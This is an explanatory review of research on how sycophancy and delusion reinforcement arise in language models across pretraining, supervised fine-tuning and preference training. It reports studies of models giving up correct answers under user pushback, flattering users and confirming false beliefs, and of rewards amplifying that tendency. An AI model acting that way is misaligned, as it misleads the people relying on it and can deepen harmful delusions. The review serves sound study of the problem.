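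Suppose a model agrees with a user's false theory 20% of the time. Each reply that corrects the user scores 1 point. Nine in ten agreeing replies are clumsy and score 0, but one in ten is eloquent and scores 4. Agreeing replies average 0.4 points, so the reward appears to favour correction.

| Strength of training (β) | Average weight of agreeing replies | Average weight of correcting replies | Agreement after training |
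|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 19% |
| 1 | 6.36 | 2.72 | 37% |
| 2 | 299 | 7.39 | 91% |

Weak training makes the model agree slightly less often, but stronger training on the same reward makes it agree almost every time. A developer who compared only average scores would miss this.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the people who rate replies. The reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply in such a pair with probability *P*. If the reward model can represent their preferences accurately, the learned reward favours agreement when the average of ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) over these pairs is positive.

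This means that a majority is not enough. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. The average is

0.9 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −0.09,

so the reward leans slightly towards correction. Raters who firmly reject a few blatant endorsements of delusions could therefore cancel out many mild preferences for agreement. Raters who never see such replies could not.

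The researchers suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because a rater who holds the misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it. They have not tested this. Their concern would apply to the thumbs ratings that OpenAI added as a reward in April 2025, since ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement higher than correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on a substantial minority of prompts, roughly 30% to 40%.

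The team then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

These experiments are good evidence that rewards can amplify sycophancy, but they can't show where the original tendency came from, because the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

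Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from agreeing replies to false beliefs. If *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies, the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = max(0, ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀) / β).

In the example with β = 1, a penalty of about 0.85 points brings agreement back down to 20%. The penalty removes only the agreement that the reward added, so a habit learned earlier would remain. The researchers derived this correction but did not test it, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy. Agreement is also hard to detect in practice, since a reply can endorse a belief through its framing without saying "you're right".

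### A jump without a preference for agreement

The largest measured effect of preference training doesn't seem to come from people's liking for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues tested three checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developer publishes its training data. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that it correct itself immediately. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 32% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

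The preference data does not appear to have rewarded agreement with users. A judge model found that 5.9% of preferred replies agreed with the user's stance, compared with 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two replies endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred reply 10.6% of the time. Of about 260,000 examples, only 11 contained a user correcting a fact, and the model did not wrongly back down in any of them.

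The increase came mainly from the choice of models that wrote the replies. For nearly half of the pairs, OLMo's developers used Qwen3-32B to write the preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected one. They expected OLMo to learn from the difference in quality. But the larger Qwen model was also 22.5 times as sycophantic under pushback, and OLMo learned that difference too, although it didn't show in individual replies.

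When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the student gave way only 0.6% of the time. They then trained students on 15 different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio of the preferred teacher's sycophancy rate to the rejected teacher's explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible for the sycophancy made almost no difference, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

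Swapping the labels is strong causal evidence because the prompts and replies stay the same. It shows that preference training can greatly increase sycophancy, but it doesn't support the usual explanation that human raters enjoy being agreed with, since the increase didn't require that. The experiment cannot show where Qwen3-32B acquired its own sycophancy.

The effect depends heavily on the training recipe. In Tülu 3 8B, another open model, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy on the same test. When the researchers repeated Tülu's DPO stage with replies from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

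### High scores before preference training

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is a secondary cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B at each main stage of training, using three benchmarks. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues against it. The Perez benchmark is the opinion test from 2022. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's premise.

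| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
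| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the checkpoint after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training on the Perez benchmark, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still match it about half the time. Tülu 3's final score is 43.5 points above that 50% baseline. The base model accounts for 22.1 of those points, SFT added 12.7, preference training 7.2 and the final stage 1.5. Preference training therefore supplied about a sixth of the excess, which is still a secondary share but larger than the 8% implied by the 92% figure.

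OLMo 3's score on this benchmark rose most in the final training stage, by 11.7 points. This stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which mainly scores answers that a program can check. People's preference for agreement therefore seems unlikely to explain the increase, but some other side effect of reward might.

The SycEval results also seem to contradict those of Blank and colleagues, who tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. DPO raised the odds of giving in about 3.5-fold in their test but only 1.15-fold on SycEval. Their test used one-line objections on questions with short answers, whereas SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments with supporting citations. The SFT checkpoint already gave in to SycEval's rebuttals 60.5% of the time, which left less room for an increase, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. The stage that appears responsible evidently depends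 on how the user pushes back.

### What SFT might teach

To find out which data could have taught sycophancy, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that separates answers agreeing with the user from answers disagreeing. Adding this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 considerably more sycophantic in open-ended replies but had almost no effect on OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated the direction.

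SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family came from SFT. Many of their examples involved personas and named people, and used cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun". These scores are suggestive at best, because a direction that responds to a pleasant tone could give a high score to text that teaches no false agreement. Preferred replies also scored higher than rejected ones in all three families, so the preference data pushed somewhat toward sycophancy too.

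However, training a model to sound warm may by itself make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a model rewrote replies to sound more caring. It was told to validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while preserving every factual detail. Models trained on the rewritten replies became less reliable and more sycophantic. This suggests that an SFT dataset could have this effect even if every statement in it were true. If a developer chose the warm tone because customers like it, people's preferences would still have influenced the model, but not as a reward in training.

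Yang and colleagues also cannot rule out an indirect influence of preference training, because preference-trained commercial models wrote much of the SFT data for all three families. This is more worrying given the Qwen experiment, which showed that a teacher's sycophancy can pass to a student through replies that look neutral. Imitating only the preferred replies had a weaker effect in that experiment, but SFT uses far more data.

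### Influence and firmness

Yao and colleagues think that earlier studies disagreed partly because they relied on how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends both on how strongly a suggestion influences the model and on how firmly the model held its answer to begin with. To separate these, they read the probabilities a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question, with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". If *p* is the probability of an option, then

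gap = ln *p*(model's own answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer),

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer at first | 60% | 95% |
| Probability of the suggested wrong answer at first | 20% | 1% |
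| Gap before the suggestion | 1.10 | 4.55 |
| Push from the suggestion | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Gap after the suggestion | −0.40 | 1.55 |
| Result | Switches to the wrong answer | Keeps the correct answer |

The suggestion influenced the post-trained model twice as much as it did the base model, but only the base model changed its answer. The post-trained model would therefore score as less sycophantic on a test that counts changed answers.

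Yao and colleagues applied these measures to 13 checkpoints from five lineages, where a lineage is a base model and the versions trained from it. Post-training typically made models much firmer, widening the gap between their top two answers by a factor of two to twenty. Suggestions already influenced every base model, and some kinds consistently had more effect than others. For example, a professor's claim had more effect than that of a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". The researchers chose ten such comparisons and tested them on four datasets. Base models and their released descendants agreed in 196 of 200 cases.

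Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, but it is fairly weak in base models. Mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had at least half as much effect as the professor's endorsement. So part of what looks like deference may just be a tendency to repeat a letter that recently appeared.

### Giving way in conversation

The results were different when the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues divided the questions into five groups by how certain the model was of its answer. In nearly every group, base models dropped a correct answer at most 20% of the time. Released models dropped more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

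Sycophancy was already present after SFT. Tülu 3 was sycophantic most often at its SFT checkpoint, and DPO then reduced the rate. In the older OLMo 2, the rate rose at SFT and again at each later stage. Reward training is therefore not necessary for sycophancy, although it can increase it.

Post-trained models gave in even more often when the user proposed a particular wrong answer. They adopted it in 12% to 52% of cases when the suggestion came with the question, but in 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their own answer. At every post-trained stage, OLMo 2 gave up all of the answers it was most certain of. Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance. A model that treated the user's opinion as evidence should have been less likely to change its answer when it was more certain.

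Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute more of the sycophancy to post-training. They tested base and released models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier reply from the assistant. In four families, the base model switched from a right answer to the wrong one less than 5% as often as the released model. Llama 3.1's base model did so in 11 cases, and the released version in about 5,950.

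These counts exaggerate the difference if a base model struggles with the format, since it can only abandon answers that it first gets right. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem for OLMo 2 by reporting how often the model followed the misleading cue on questions it could answer, which was 5.3% of the time as a base model and 57.7% after SFT. The internal direction associated with the behaviour was also close to its final form after SFT.

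Yao and colleagues found the opposite with simple suggestions in the prompt, which changed base models' answers more often than released models' answers. The choice of cues may explain the difference. Only one of the seven cues that Gupta and colleagues used was a plain suggestion by the user, and it was the only one that left a clear trace in the base models' activations. Base models may be affected by explicit claims but mostly not by subtler pressure until post-training trains them to use their context more.

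The exception in Gupta and colleagues' study was Qwen 2.5, whose base model followed the cues even more often than the released version did. Its developer had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter some of its pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned partly from other chatbots. Gupta and colleagues could not test this explanation.

### Thirty lineages

The largest study, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), suggests that giving way in conversation can begin during pretraining. It followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. The prompts describe a moral decision, such as baking peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict, which calls the act either wrong or acceptable. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark. The main score is how much more likely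 the model is to reverse the verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

This control is important for base models, which often change their answers for no good reason. At the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B reversed 46% of verdicts after the neutral remark alone.

In most lineages, disagreement had an additional effect before post-training began, but the effect appeared at different times:

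| Model | When the effect of disagreement appeared |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | Already present at the earliest pretraining checkpoint tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | Jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, after its developer added data containing instructions |
| Apertus 8B | Rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT |

Post-training then raised or lowered the score, by a median of 0.11. In OLMo 3, for example, one kind of post-training lowered it and another raised it.

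These results may differ from those of Yao and colleagues partly because Huang and Cai supplied the model's first answer, whereas Yao and colleagues let each model answer for itself. A model may abandon a supplied answer more easily than one it chose itself. Yao and colleagues also had only three base models that could complete the conversational test. An earlier study that they cite found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged, which is closer to Huang and Cai's result. On balance, some base models do give way in conversation, but pretraining does not always produce this behavior.

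Huang and Cai also found that post-training matters much more for which questions a model gives way on. A base model's pattern predicted very little of the pattern in the released model trained from it. For models that went through SFT, the SFT checkpoint predicted part of the final pattern, and the DPO checkpoint usually predicted most of it. For Tülu 3 8B, knowing how the DPO checkpoint responded to pressure removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a model trained differently from the same base.

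In the peanut case, two released models built from the same Llama 3.1 base, Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama, reacted very differently when the user disagreed. Hermes 3's chance of reversing the verdict rose from 12% to 94%, while Llama's rose only from 49% to 60%.

If reinforcement of delusions works similarly, pretraining could give a model a general tendency to agree with users, and post-training could determine which delusions it accepts. The model might then accept a user's theory about physics but reject one about poisoned food. Developers could train away the cases they had thought of and leave others unchanged.

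### Sycophancy as a character

A base model also learns very early what a sycophant is like. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied OLMo 3 7B at 17 points during pretraining. They had the model continue descriptions of a fictional character with a trait or its opposite. As with the Assistant Axis, they took the average difference in activations between the two cases as the direction for that trait. They could then use this direction to make the model express the trait more strongly.

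Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract a working direction for sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from very early checkpoints could still make the fully post-trained assistant more sycophantic. The researchers conclude that pretraining supplies such traits and that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. In OLMo 3, adding the sycophancy direction had less effect after DPO than before it.

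That last result doesn't contradict the finding that DPO made OLMo 3 give way more often, because it measures how far researchers can push the model towards sycophancy, not how sycophantic the model is without their intervention. An early sycophancy direction is also weak evidence about what a base model normally does, since a model can be capable of sycophancy without tending towards it. But the direction does show that later rewards would not have to create the behaviour from nothing, which makes it more plausible that they amplify it.

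Something found in a base model doesn't necessarily come from human writing, because developers now put instructions and assistant-style replies into pretraining too. OLMo 3's late jump coincided with such data, and chatbots probably wrote some of it. Such data less easily explains a sycophancy direction that appears after 0.22% of pretraining, though even early web text may contain some chatbot transcripts. A base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would give a cleaner test.

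### Has anyone tested delusion reinforcement this way?

No published study seems to follow delusion reinforcement from a base model through SFT, preference training and release. The stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy mostly use models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, in English, with one or two turns and a choice between short answers. Commercial chatbots are probably much larger, and the worst conversations last for hundreds of turns. GPT-5's behaviour in August 2025 suggests that a developer can greatly reduce sycophancy while leaving much delusion reinforcement, so the two may develop differently during training.

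The closest evidence comes from the part of ELEPHANT that tests whether a model accepts a premise it should have questioned. Yang and colleagues found that base models already did this often, and that the rate changed fairly little during training for most models. Validation of the user's feelings, by contrast, jumped at SFT in every model family. Base models also rarely validated anyone's emotions when Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked them to portray a sycophant, though the researchers' choice of prompts may partly explain this.

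Accepting a premise is much closer to reinforcing a delusion than offering comfort is, so this favours a pretraining origin. But ELEPHANT's premises are ordinary assumptions in requests for advice, such as a user's one-sided account of a quarrel. A base model that accepts those might still reject the idea that number plates carry secret messages, or it might accept that idea even more readily because the user's message reads like the opening of a story.

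Researchers could run the missing experiment now on OLMo 3 7B, whose earlier checkpoints are public. The released version confirmed delusions in more than half of its replies in Aquilina and colleagues' tests with simulated users. The main difficulty is choosing a fair conversation. Most of the chatbot replies in DelusionEval came from GPT-4o, so a base model that continued those histories might just imitate a chatbot that had already been through preference training. It would be better to start with the user's first message, or with a history in which the assistant answered sensibly. The researchers would also need matched conversations without a delusion, because a base model that makes strange claims whatever the user says is not reinforcing anyone's beliefs.
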